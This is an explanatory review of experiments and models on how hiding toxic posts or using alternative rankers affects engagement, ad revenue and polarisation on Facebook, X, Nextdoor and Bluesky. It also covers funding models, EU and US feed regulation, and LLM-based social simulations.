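*Toxic Content and User Engagement on Social Media* (Beknazar-Yuzbashev, Jiménez-Durán and colleagues, 2025) reports an experiment from the summer of 2022 in which 742 people, recruited mostly through Twitter ads, installed a browser extension. After two weeks of ordinary use, the extension began hiding toxic posts, comments and replies on Facebook, Twitter and YouTube for about half of them. A classifier scored each text from 0 to 1, and the extension hid anything above 0.3, a score that roughly means three in ten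 people would call the text rude, disrespectful or unreasonable. It usually hid a post in less than half a second, and the next post moved up to fill the gap. In total, it hid about 6.6% of the content the platforms served.

| Change when toxic posts were hidden | Facebook | Twitter |
|---|---|---|
| Time spent | −9% | no significant change |
| Ads seen | −27% | −6% (borderline) |
| Ads clicked | −19% | −20% |
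| Comment sections opened | −24% | −13% |

Time on YouTube fell by 7%. An index combining all the engagement measures on the three platforms fell by 0.054 standard deviations. The drop was largest among people who had been seeing the most toxic material. With a more conservative estimate of the margin of error, the combined result is only borderline significant, but the Facebook result remains significant.

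The number of ads people saw on Facebook fell three times as much as the time they spent there, because they also viewed fewer posts per minute. A company that measured only time spent would therefore underestimate its loss. Likes and other public reactions changed little, so toxic posts seem to have increased viewing more than participation.

People spent about 2 fewer minutes a day on the three platforms where harmful posts were hidden, but 1.8 more minutes a day on 38 other sites, mainly rival social networks such as Reddit. Part of the cost of hiding these posts therefore comes from a platform acting alone. If every platform hid them, users would have fewer places to go, and each company might lose less.

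The average toxicity of what the participants wrote also fell, by 30% on Facebook and 25% on Twitter. This is an average per post, so it doesn't simply reflect people posting less. The total number of toxic posts can fall because people are less active. In the experiment reported in *Hate in the Time of Algorithms* (2025), for example, users shared fewer toxic posts mainly because they viewed fewer posts.

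When Nyhan and colleagues demoted like-minded sources on Facebook, time spent didn't change significantly, which is evidence against the objection that any interference with a carefully tuned feed might reduce use. Beknazar-Yuzbashev and colleagues also found that hiding toxic posts had hardly changed the mix of the 26 subjects they checked, which ranged from politics to pets.

### Curiosity and welfare

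Users leave when toxic posts are removed, but that doesn't necessarily mean they like those posts. The same team tested this in a survey experiment with 4,120 people, showing some of them more toxic posts than it showed others. Those who saw more toxic posts were 6.1 percentage points (18%) more likely to open the comments, although this earned them nothing and took up their time.

The researchers then asked how much money people would want for reading more posts of the same kind. There was some evidence that people wanted more for reading a hateful post than a similar neutral one, which suggests that they disliked it. Profanity made no significant difference to the amount, and people found the profane post more entertaining than the clean version. "Toxic" therefore covers both posts that readers would rather not see and posts they enjoy, so a classifier that hides all of them probably costs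 a platform more than necessary.

Beknazar-Yuzbashev, Jiménez-Durán and Stalinski (2024), in *A Model of Harmful Yet Engaging Content on Social Media*, argue that a platform funded by advertising can profit from content that harms its users if that content leads them to spend more time on the platform. For example, a woman who sees an insult to her home town may want to read the replies, even though she would rather not have seen the insult.

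A small invented version shows how the two can come apart. Let *t* be the minutes she spends on the site and *h* the amount of such content in her feed:

value to the user = (10 + h) × t − t²/2 − 14 × h

The first term makes each extra minute worth more to her when there are insults, the second makes extra minutes worth less the longer she stays, and the third subtracts the harm of having seen the insults. Her best choice is to stay for 10 + h minutes. With no insults, she stays for 10 minutes and gets a value of 50. When h is 2, she stays for 12 minutes and gets 44. A company paid by the minute therefore earns 20% more by making her worse off. A company that charged her for access would earn less, because she would pay less to join, although this may not hold if she joins mainly because other people have.

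This user makes a sensible decision about every minute and still ends up worse off, whereas the user in the model by Kleinberg and colleagues acts on impulse.

### Offensive posts on Nextdoor

Nextdoor, a network for neighbours who join under their real names and addresses, ran two trials that seem to suggest less harmful ranking may not cost platforms money. Grüning and Katsaros (2026) analysed both, each with 100,000 users, in *Filtering Offensive Content Changes Its Visibility but Not User Behavior*. In the second, which began in November 2023, a filter scored posts as soon as people wrote them and cut views of offensive ones by 95%. Over the next 60 days, visits, posts read and ads viewed did not change significantly.

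They call this good news for platforms that fear losing engagement, but the filter had very little to remove, because offensive posts had made up less than 0.1% of the posts people viewed. The extension on Facebook, Twitter and YouTube hid more than sixty times that share.

The result for ads is also imprecise. Ad views fell by about 5% more in the filtered group than in the other group. Judging by the published averages and test statistic, the true effect could be anywhere from a fall of about 11% to a rise of 1 or 2%. For a company that depends on advertising, that could mean a painful loss or a small gain. People on Nextdoor also didn't write fewer offensive posts, so the increase in politeness among Facebook and Twitter users may depend on how much hostility they had been seeing.

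### Five alternative rankers

In *The Prosocial Ranking Challenge*, Stray, Baker and colleagues (2026) tested whether a platform could do better by changing what it promotes than by hiding posts, which is a blunt method. They tested five new ranking algorithms, three from a competition they held and two of their own. The experiment ran from September 2024 to February 2025 with 9,386 Americans. A browser extension applied the algorithms to participants' Facebook, X and Reddit feeds, except in a control group, whose feeds kept their usual order.

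Several of the rankers drew on bridging-based ranking, which favours content that people on opposing sides both value. One, called Diverse Approval, asked a language model how valuable, interesting and engaging an average Republican and an average Democrat would find each political post, on a scale from 1 to 5. It accepted a post only if both scores were at least 3, and preferred posts with a higher value of

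bridging score = the lower of the two parties' scores

If a post scores 5 with Republicans and 1 with Democrats, and another scores 3 with each, a ranker that adds up reactions treats them the same, but this one rejects the first and accepts the second.

Two other rankers instead moved posts and comments up if a classifier found reasoning, compassion, respect, curiosity, shared interests or a personal story in them. One of the two also moved down insults, threats, fearmongering and moral outrage. The remaining two rankers added either posts that defied political stereotypes, such as a Democrat's argument against reparations, or news from reliable outlets.

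The table shows each ranker's effect on affective polarisation, in standard deviations (SD), and on time spent, as a percentage of average use. Figures in brackets are not statistically significant at the 5% level.

| Ranker | Polarisation | Facebook time | X time | Reddit time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Raise constructive posts | (−0.015) | (−6%) | (+5%) | (−11%) |
| Raise constructive posts, lower toxic ones | −0.042 | −7% | +16% | −12% |
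| Add posts that defy stereotypes | (−0.020) | −8% | +12% | (−8%) |
| Add reliable news | −0.044 | −7% | (+6%) | (−2%) |
| Diverse Approval | (−0.011) | (+1%) | −17% | (+1%) |

With all five rankers combined, polarisation fell by 0.027 SD. Daily use fell by 0.37 minutes (about 7%) on Facebook and 0.2 minutes (about 11%) on Reddit, but rose by 0.32 minutes (about 11%) on X. The combined time figures are almost identical to those for the first two rankers alone, which started about a month before the rest. A simple average of the five would put the rise on X at only 0.13 minutes, so the combined figure probably overstates how much a typical alternative ranker would increase use there.

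People reported slightly worse experiences on the platforms (by 0.038 SD), mainly because of the two rankers that added news or stereotype-defying posts from unfamiliar accounts. Stray and colleagues found no significant change in well-being, knowledge of the news, empathy for the other party or support for political violence.

The second ranker looks like the best of the five, since it reduced polarisation without making people's experiences detectably worse. It would still have reduced the time users spent on Facebook by 7%. Diverse Approval, the purest form of bridging in the group, did little for polarisation and reduced use of X. These results may reflect this version more than bridging itself, because the ranker relied on a language model's predictions of what each party would value, and the team hadn't systematically checked those predictions against real people.

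Stray and colleagues conclude that economic trade-offs don't rule out healthier algorithms. Their results support this for X, where some changes seem to have helped both users and the company. The results are unlikely to support it for every platform, because platforms differ in how well they have tuned their feeds to keep people using them. But when Piccardi and colleagues demoted hostile political posts on X, people spent slightly less time there. That experiment lasted ten days and the one by Stray and colleagues lasted six months, so their results don't necessarily conflict.

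### Turning down the most extreme users

William Brady had argued that rankers exploit people's attention to moral and emotional posts. He and his colleagues tested another design on Bluesky, which resembles X but lets outsiders build feeds. They randomly assigned 2,000 American Democrats and Republicans to one of three feeds for eight weeks around the 2024 election. One ranked posts by predicted engagement, another was chronological, and the third, called "diversified extremity", reduced the influence of extreme users.

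According to Northwestern University's *‘Diversifying’ social feeds cuts exposure to toxic content, preserves enjoyment*, the engagement feed showed people about 37% more moral outrage than the chronological one before the election and nearly 80% more after it. Kellogg Insight's *Can We Take the Doom Out of Scrolling?* (2026) reports that the engagement feed also showed 57.3% more political posts after the election. The diversified feed contained less outrage and toxicity than the engagement feed, and after the election its users said they enjoyed Bluesky more than the engagement group did. According to an outside summary of *Redesigning algorithms to intervene on social norm misperceptions during a national election*, the diversified feed reduced the broader category of posts about group conflict, morality or emotion by only around 6–7%.

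Brady told Kellogg Insight that the feed made no "top-down decision about content itself" and only evened out the influence of different users. Northwestern University, however, says the feed demoted people who posted constantly and also made toxic posts less likely to appear and constructive ones more likely. The experiment therefore doesn't show whether demoting the most frequent posters would be enough without a classifier to judge what they write. Facebook's "Sparing Sharing" proposal would have come closer to testing that.

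Brady thinks the supposed trade-off between divisive content and engagement "may be overstated". The enjoyment result is encouraging, but people can use a feed less even if they enjoy it more. The engagement feed also didn't significantly change how much people posted, liked or shared, which suggests it was less effective than the feeds Meta and TikTok have spent years tuning. Matching it on enjoyment is therefore weak evidence about what those companies would lose.

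### What the changes would do to ad revenue

The earlier formula for ad revenue (price × ad load × time spent × users) gives a rough estimate for Facebook. The estimate assumes that Facebook brought in half of Meta's advertising revenue in 2025, or $98 billion, and that people on phones and outside America would respond as the participants did. It also assumes that the number of users and the price of an ad would stay the same. In the first two rows below, ads per minute also stay the same.

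| Result applied to all of Facebook | Change | Annual ad revenue |
|---|---|---|
| Alternative rankers, time spent | −6.5% | −$6.4 billion |
| Hiding toxic posts, time spent | −9.2% | −$9.0 billion |
| Hiding toxic posts, ads seen | −27% | −$26 billion |

The statistical margin around the first figure is about $2 billion to $11 billion, and the assumptions are a larger source of uncertainty. Still, $6.4 billion a year is nearly four times the most that Meta will pay annually under its settlement with the states. If managers believed anything like these numbers, profit alone would explain why they kept their existing ranking. By the same arithmetic, a less harmful ranker would raise X's ad revenue by about 11%, so profit doesn't explain well why X hasn't adopted one, unless its own tests have had different results.

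If a platform showed fewer ads, the price of each might rise because advertisers would be bidding for a scarcer product. When the number of ads falls by a fraction x, the price has to rise by x ÷ (1 − x) to keep revenue level. The price would have to rise 7% to offset the drop in ads under the alternative rankers, which seems possible for a company whose prices rose 9% in 2025 anyway. Offsetting the drop in ads users saw when toxic posts disappeared would take a 37% rise, which seems unlikely.

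Advertisers might also pay more to appear in a calmer feed, though Beknazar-Yuzbashev and colleagues doubt that this would make much difference. After Elon Musk bought Twitter and many advertisers complained about what appeared near their ads, the average price of a thousand ad views there fell 61%, from $1.75 in 2022 to $0.68 in 2023, but it recovered to $2.23 in 2024. Other changes at the company may also have affected the price. Still, if a platform expects advertisers' objections to fade, it has less reason to reduce harmful content for their sake.

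### Longer periods, phones and creators

All of these estimates could change sign over a longer period. When Facebook switched off its demotions of low-quality posts, activity rose at first but was lower after two years. The engagement lost by hiding toxic posts showed no sign of recovering within six weeks, but six weeks would have been too short to reveal Facebook's reversal. Stray and colleagues cite industry experience that users adjust to a new ranker within about three months, so their experiment had a better chance of capturing the lasting effect. But their figures for time spent are averages over the whole period, so they don't show whether the loss on Facebook was shrinking by the end.

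A small gain in retention would make up for the ad revenue lost when people spend less time on a platform. If a calmer feed cut time per user by 6.5% but kept an extra 1% of users each month, monthly ad revenue would pass its old level in the seventh month, and the company would recover all the lost revenue by the thirteenth. Managers relying on the usual test of one or two weeks would have rejected the change. Nobody has shown that calmer ranking improves retention by this much, but the experiments with browser extensions couldn't easily have detected it, because they followed people who had agreed to take part and who often dropped out for unrelated reasons. Of about 17,000 people who installed the extension for the Prosocial Ranking Challenge, little more than half kept it for a week.

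Browser extensions also can't alter a phone app. Participants in the toxicity experiment did only 56% of their Facebook browsing on a computer, so the extension hid about 2.8% of all the Facebook content they saw, compared with 4.9% of what they saw on a computer. Hiding toxic content on phones as well might have reduced use further. But people might instead have moved from the altered computer feed to the unaltered phone feed, which would make the measured loss too large. Twitter participants also posted less from their phones, which is evidence against such a shift. People may still look for different things on a computer than on a phone, where most social media use happens.

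The largest unknown is how creators would respond. A few thousand altered feeds are too few for a politician or publisher to notice. If Facebook changed everyone's ranking, the Polish party that blamed the algorithm for its negative posts would have less reason to write them. Stray and colleagues therefore expect larger benefits than they measured. Costs might also fall, since creators would have an incentive to find calmer material that still holds people's attention. But creators could equally fill feeds with insincere personal stories, or whatever else scores well with the new classifier, or move their angriest work to a rival platform. A platform could find out by changing the ranker for everyone in one country and comparing posts and ad revenue there with those in similar countries.

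## Whether other funding or rules would change what is ranked

If milder ranking would cost Facebook billions of dollars in advertising, one remedy is to fund feeds some other way, which critics who write about attention tend to favour. Zuboff would rather cut off companies' supply of data. Critics of market power want people to be able to leave a platform, or at least to choose who ranks their feed. Defenders of the industry prefer to add surveys and controls to existing feeds.

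### Charging users

*Online Business Models, Digital Ads, and User Welfare* (Acemoglu, Huttenlocher and colleagues, 2025) compares advertising with subscription in a mathematical model. A platform can charge for its entertainment or interrupt it with ads for one firm's product. The product suits only some users, and an ad gives each user a hint about whether it suits her. Ads sometimes make the product look right for users it doesn't suit. Sophisticated users allow for this, but naive users underestimate how often it happens, perhaps because they don't realise how closely a company has tailored the ad to them.

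After seeing an appealing ad, a user should believe that the product suits her with probability

belief = φ₁ × q ÷ (φ₁ × q + φ₀ × (1 − q))

where q is the share of people the product suits, φ₁ is the chance that the ad appeals to one of them, and φ₀ is the chance that it appeals to anyone else. Suppose q is 0.5, φ₁ is 0.7 and φ₀ is 0.3, and that naive users think φ₀ is zero. Half of each group will find the ad appealing.

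| Belief that the product is suitable | Sophisticated user | Naive user |
|---|---|---|
| After an appealing ad | 70% | 100% |
| After an unappealing ad | 30% | 23% |
| Average | 50% | 62% |

In this model, ads leave the average belief of sophisticated users at 50%, so these users buy no more in total than before. Only naive users buy more, so they are the only people worth advertising to, and the platform shows them ads until they are barely willing to stay. The firm raises its price because demand has grown, and sophisticated users pay the higher price even if they never open the app. Both groups end up worse off than if the platform didn't exist.

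In the basic model, subscription does better than advertising but leaves users only as well off as they would be without the platform. This is because the platform is a monopoly and charges users the full value of its entertainment to them. Acemoglu and colleagues find that a tax on advertising revenue would help if it were high enough to push the platform towards subscriptions.

A lower tax might not change ranking. If Facebook would lose $6.4 billion a year by ranking less harmfully, a 20% tax on ad revenue would reduce the loss to $5.1 billion, and the existing feed would still be more profitable. Acemoglu and colleagues can't test this with their model, because they take the platform's content as given. They suggest that advertising may also encourage more addictive or upsetting content, but leave that for later research.

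Beknazar-Yuzbashev and colleagues come close to the opposite conclusion about funding. They used their experiment with Facebook's ads to simulate an ad-free version of the site that charged everyone the same fee. It made about as much profit as the ad-funded site, but users benefited less because people mind paying far more than they mind seeing ads. When the simulated users could choose between ads and a fee, about 17% paid.

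These results conflict less than they seem to, because Beknazar-Yuzbashev and colleagues infer value from how people use Facebook. That would not reveal a regretted purchase or a higher price in a shop, which cause most of the harm in the other model. But they hold the quality of content constant, so neither study shows whether paying users would get a less hostile feed. If only 17% paid, little would probably change, because Facebook would still earn money from everyone else for each minute they spent there.

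 Meta already sells Europeans a version of Facebook and Instagram without ads, and the fee removes the ads but not the ranking of posts.

### What Netflix and Spotify rank for

Netflix shows how subscription funding changes a company's motives. Netflix's *Q4 25 Shareholder Letter* (2026) reports revenue of $45.2 billion for 2025, of which a little over $1.5 billion, or about 3%, came from ads. Its revenue in the second quarter of 2026 grew 13% on the year before, although viewing in the first half of the year grew only 2%, according to its *Q2 26 Shareholder Letter* (2026). Netflix says that "not all hours are equal" and that it also judges engagement by quality and variety. It expects live events in 2026 to take just over 5% of its content budget and supply about 1% of viewing hours. They would be a poor investment for a company paid by the minute, but they account for six of Netflix's ten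 best days for new subscriptions in five years.

Netflix's recommender also seems to promote variety. Kellogg Insight's *What Lures Netflix Viewers?* describes research in which the current system outperformed simpler ones, such as showing everybody the most popular titles, and led people to watch a wider range of programmes.

Subscribers still spent more than 97 billion hours on Netflix in the first half of 2026, or roughly half an hour a day for each of the nearly one billion people the company says it reaches. A subscription service needs people to renew, but they can do so as readily out of habit as out of satisfaction. Netflix also commissions or licenses its programmes, so its record provides little evidence of how subscriptions would affect a feed of posts by strangers.

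Spotify, which earns most of its revenue from subscriptions, has a different reason to rank against its listeners' interests. Under its Discovery Mode, an artist or label can ask for extra promotion of a song in settings such as radio and autoplay. Spotify charges nothing in advance but keeps 30% of the royalties from the resulting plays in those settings. The rights holder therefore needs about 43% more plays there to break even, and Spotify gains whenever it replaces a full-price song with a discounted one that listeners like equally well. This incentive resembles the attention rents that O'Reilly and his co-authors describe at Amazon, and it does not depend on advertising.

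### Limits on data

Europe has gone furthest towards Zuboff's remedy. In November 2023 Meta began asking users in the European Union to either accept personalised ads or pay for a version without them. The European Commission decided that this "pay or consent" offer broke the Digital Markets Act, a competition law for the largest platforms, because it gave people no equivalent service that used less of their data. It fined Meta €200 million in April 2025. That December the Commission announced that, from January 2026, Meta would let users choose less personalised ads without paying.

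This choice is close to the narrower rule that could test Zuboff's theory against the attention theory, because it limits the use of people's histories for selling ads but not for ranking posts. If people who chose it got less provocative feeds, that would support Zuboff. A finding of no change would be harder to interpret, because Meta may use the same ranking system for everyone.

The Digital Services Act regulates ranking directly by requiring very large platforms to offer at least one version of each recommender that doesn't use profiling, the use of personal data to predict things about an individual. But a feed can meet this rule and still rank by engagement. TikTok's alternative, for example, shows videos that are popular locally and around the world. In simulations by D'Ignazi and colleagues, giving heavy weight to likes and shares increased the reading of extreme content even when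 everyone saw the same list.

There is little public information on how many Europeans use these options, but older evidence suggests that few will. Cunningham and colleagues cite 2022 research that estimated that between 1% and 10% of Twitter users opted out of its ranked feed. They also cite an internal Meta test of hiding like counts. When the feature was off by default, 0.72% of users turned it on, but when it was on by default, 35% left it on.

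A platform's design can also undo a user's choice of feed. In October 2025 a Dutch court ordered Meta to let people keep a feed that isn't based on profiling, after the campaign group Bits of Freedom complained that Facebook and Instagram kept returning users to the default.

### Letting users choose the ranker

Some critics of market power want outside companies to rank the posts on a platform, an arrangement called middleware. A user who dislikes Facebook's ranking could have a newspaper or a charity order her feed instead, without leaving the platform and losing touch with her friends there.

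Bluesky works partly in this way. Anyone can run a service that sends the app an ordered list of posts, which the app then fetches and displays. Users can subscribe to several of these feeds and switch between them. Brady and his colleagues were able to test their own rankers on Bluesky because of this open system.

Middleware providers still have to pay for computing, and one that sold ads would have the same reason as Facebook to hold people's attention. Most people may also never choose a provider. Cunningham and colleagues report that on most platforms at most a few percent of people use any ranking control, though one platform raised participation as much as tenfold by making its controls easier to find.

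A few users who give negative feedback can improve the feed for others if the platform learns from them. Facebook found in 2022 that people used negative controls, such as the X that hides a post, about 0.5% as often as positive reactions. But when it trained a model to predict this negative feedback and used it in ranking, "viral inflammatory content" fell by 8–10%.

Users also try to influence each other's feeds. In *Can Users Fix Algorithms?*, Fedorova, Kitch and Podimata (2026) surveyed 100 users of recommendation platforms and found that 32 had deliberately reacted to something, or avoided reacting, for this purpose. They also mathematically model campaigns to boost content that a platform neglects. In the model, the recommender has data on only some of people's reactions and estimates the rest from broad patterns of taste. If a minority's taste is too rare to form such a pattern, the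 recommender offers the minority whatever is popular with everyone else.

Suppose fans of bestselling thrillers agree to react to a little-known poet. With enough extra reactions, the recommender detects the pattern and starts showing the poet to people who like poetry. If there are too many, it misclassifies the thriller fans as poetry lovers. Between those limits, some users get better recommendations and nobody gets worse ones. Fedorova and colleagues found similar benefits when they simulated a campaign with reading records from the website Goodreads.

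A company that wants more total engagement also benefits, because the protesters add reactions they wouldn't otherwise have made. The protest can succeed even if the company remains just as interested in engagement. A similar campaign against hostile posts would be harder, because people would have to withhold reactions and the angriest users have no reason to join.

### Ranking by survey answers

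Platforms can also ask people what they think of a post. Five of the seven companies at the workshop that Cunningham and colleagues describe already used such surveys. In a 15-day test in 2020, Facebook ranked political posts partly by whether users were likely to call them worth their time, which reduced views of misinformation by 12%.

Meta's *Adapting the Facebook Reels RecSys AI Model Based on User Feedback* (2026) reports a larger use of surveys. Facebook asks randomly chosen viewers to rate from 1 to 5 how well a short video matches their interests, then predicts everyone else's answers, as YouTube does. It modestly boosts videos with high predicted interest and moves down those with low predicted interest. In tests on more than 10 million users, low ratings fell by 6.84% and total engagement rose by 5.2%. Violations of Facebook's content rules fell by only 0.34%, which suggests that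 matching people's interests does little by itself to remove harmful material. For example, a girl worried about her weight might truthfully say that a video about fasting matches her interests.

The choice of survey question matters, and companies have a commercial reason to prefer some over others. *Retentive Relevance*, a paper by Bakhshi, Nguyen and colleagues at Meta, compared three questions about videos on a large platform's feed: whether a video was worth the viewer's time, whether it matched her interests, and how likely she was to return for more posts like it. Adding answers to the third question raised a model's accuracy in predicting who would come back the next day from 78% to 83%. Adding answers to the other two made no significant difference.

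The researchers therefore built the third question into the ranking. Over 14 days, visits per user rose by 0.03%, reports of bad content fell by 1.4% and clicks on "not interested" fell by 2.6%. These are real improvements, made without reducing use. But someone who can't stop watching might also answer that she is very likely to return. Asking whether a video was worth her time comes closer to her considered judgement, but the answers didn't help predict what the company wanted to know. Bakhshi and colleagues acknowledge that their results don't establish longer-term value to users.

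### Laws on teenagers' feeds

In 2024, New York and California passed laws that bar platforms from giving under-18s a feed that selects posts using information about the user, unless a parent consents. Teenagers can still search and see posts from accounts they follow. These laws go further than Meta's settlement with the states, which gives teenagers the option of another feed but leaves the ranked one in place.

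New York's ban takes effect 180 days after the state's attorney general issues final rules. She published draft rules in September 2025. That same month, a federal appeals court declined to block California's limits on feeds while NetChoice, a trade group for technology companies, challenged them. The court reasoned that whether a feed counts as expression depends on how its algorithm works, so a trade group couldn't argue this for all its members together. Meta then filed its own suit. California's law initially covers only users whom a company knows to be minors, but companies are due to start checking ages in January 2027.

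These laws fit the evidence on rabbit holes fairly well. TikTok's ranker responded to the interest Amnesty's test accounts showed in distressing videos, and a ranker can't do that for a teenager if it can't use her history. The laws are less suited to preventing compulsive use, because a feed of popular videos can also be endless. Comparing the sleep and mood of teenagers in New York and neighbouring states before and after the ban would be a good test, unless most parents consented.

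### Simulated networks without engagement ranking

Larooij and Törnberg (2025), in *Can We Fix Social Media?*, give a reason to doubt the premise of all these remedies, that much of the trouble comes from the ranker or the money behind it. They simulated a network of 500 users, each played by a language model with a biography based on a real American survey respondent. At each step, one user could post about a news story, repost something or follow somebody. Users saw ten posts at a time, five from accounts they followed and five from strangers, chosen mainly for how often others had reposted them.

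The network soon divided by party. Its average score on an index of political sorting was −0.84, meaning that about 92% of the connections counted were within the same group. The most popular tenth of users had 75–80% of all followers. More partisan users tended to have slightly more followers (a correlation of 0.11).

Larooij and Törnberg then replaced the popular posts from strangers with the newest ones, which removed engagement from the ranking. Attention became much more equal. The Gini coefficient for followers fell from 0.83 to 0.51, where 0 means everyone has the same number and a value close to 1 means one person has nearly all of them. But users sorted themselves by party as much as before, and the link between partisanship and influence grew stronger. Promoting posts from the other party changed little. A form of bridging-based ranking reduced sorting the most, but about 87% of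 connections were still within the same group.

Larooij and Törnberg suggest that the problem lies in how networks grow. People repost what provokes them, reposts bring new followers, and those followers decide what spreads next. If so, changing the funding or the ranking would leave part of the problem in place. But their results cover who follows whom, not how hostile the posts are or how people feel about their opponents, so a platform could have divided networks and still have fairly civil feeds.

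The method also has serious weaknesses. A language model told to play a Republican may exaggerate how Republicans behave, and *From Caricature to Collective Artifact* (2026) argues that the way researchers construct such characters drives polarisation in these simulations. *Illusory Truth or Mere Exposure?* (2026) notes that language models struggle to reproduce toxic behaviour and varied content, both of which matter here. Larooij and Törnberg found the same general patterns when they ran their basic network with two other language models, but models trained on similar text may share the same faults. *Stop Drawing Scientific Claims from LLM Social Simulations Without Robustness Audits* (2026) cites a later review in which Larooij and Törnberg themselves call validation the central challenge for the field.

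Some simulations agree with experiments on people. *Using LLM Agents to Evaluate Prosocial Interventions on Social Media Platforms* (2026) showed 13,835 simulated users real posts from X and found that adding news increased engagement with news, as a comparable study of people had found. Reproducing that result is an easier test than predicting how a whole network will form.

In the 2020 Facebook experiment, a chronological feed only slightly reduced the share of posts from like-minded sources. This fits the simulation's finding that much of the sorting comes from people's own connections. But the comparison is rough, because the people in the experiment had built their networks while Facebook was ranking their feeds, whereas Larooij and Törnberg's simulated users built theirs under each rule being tested.
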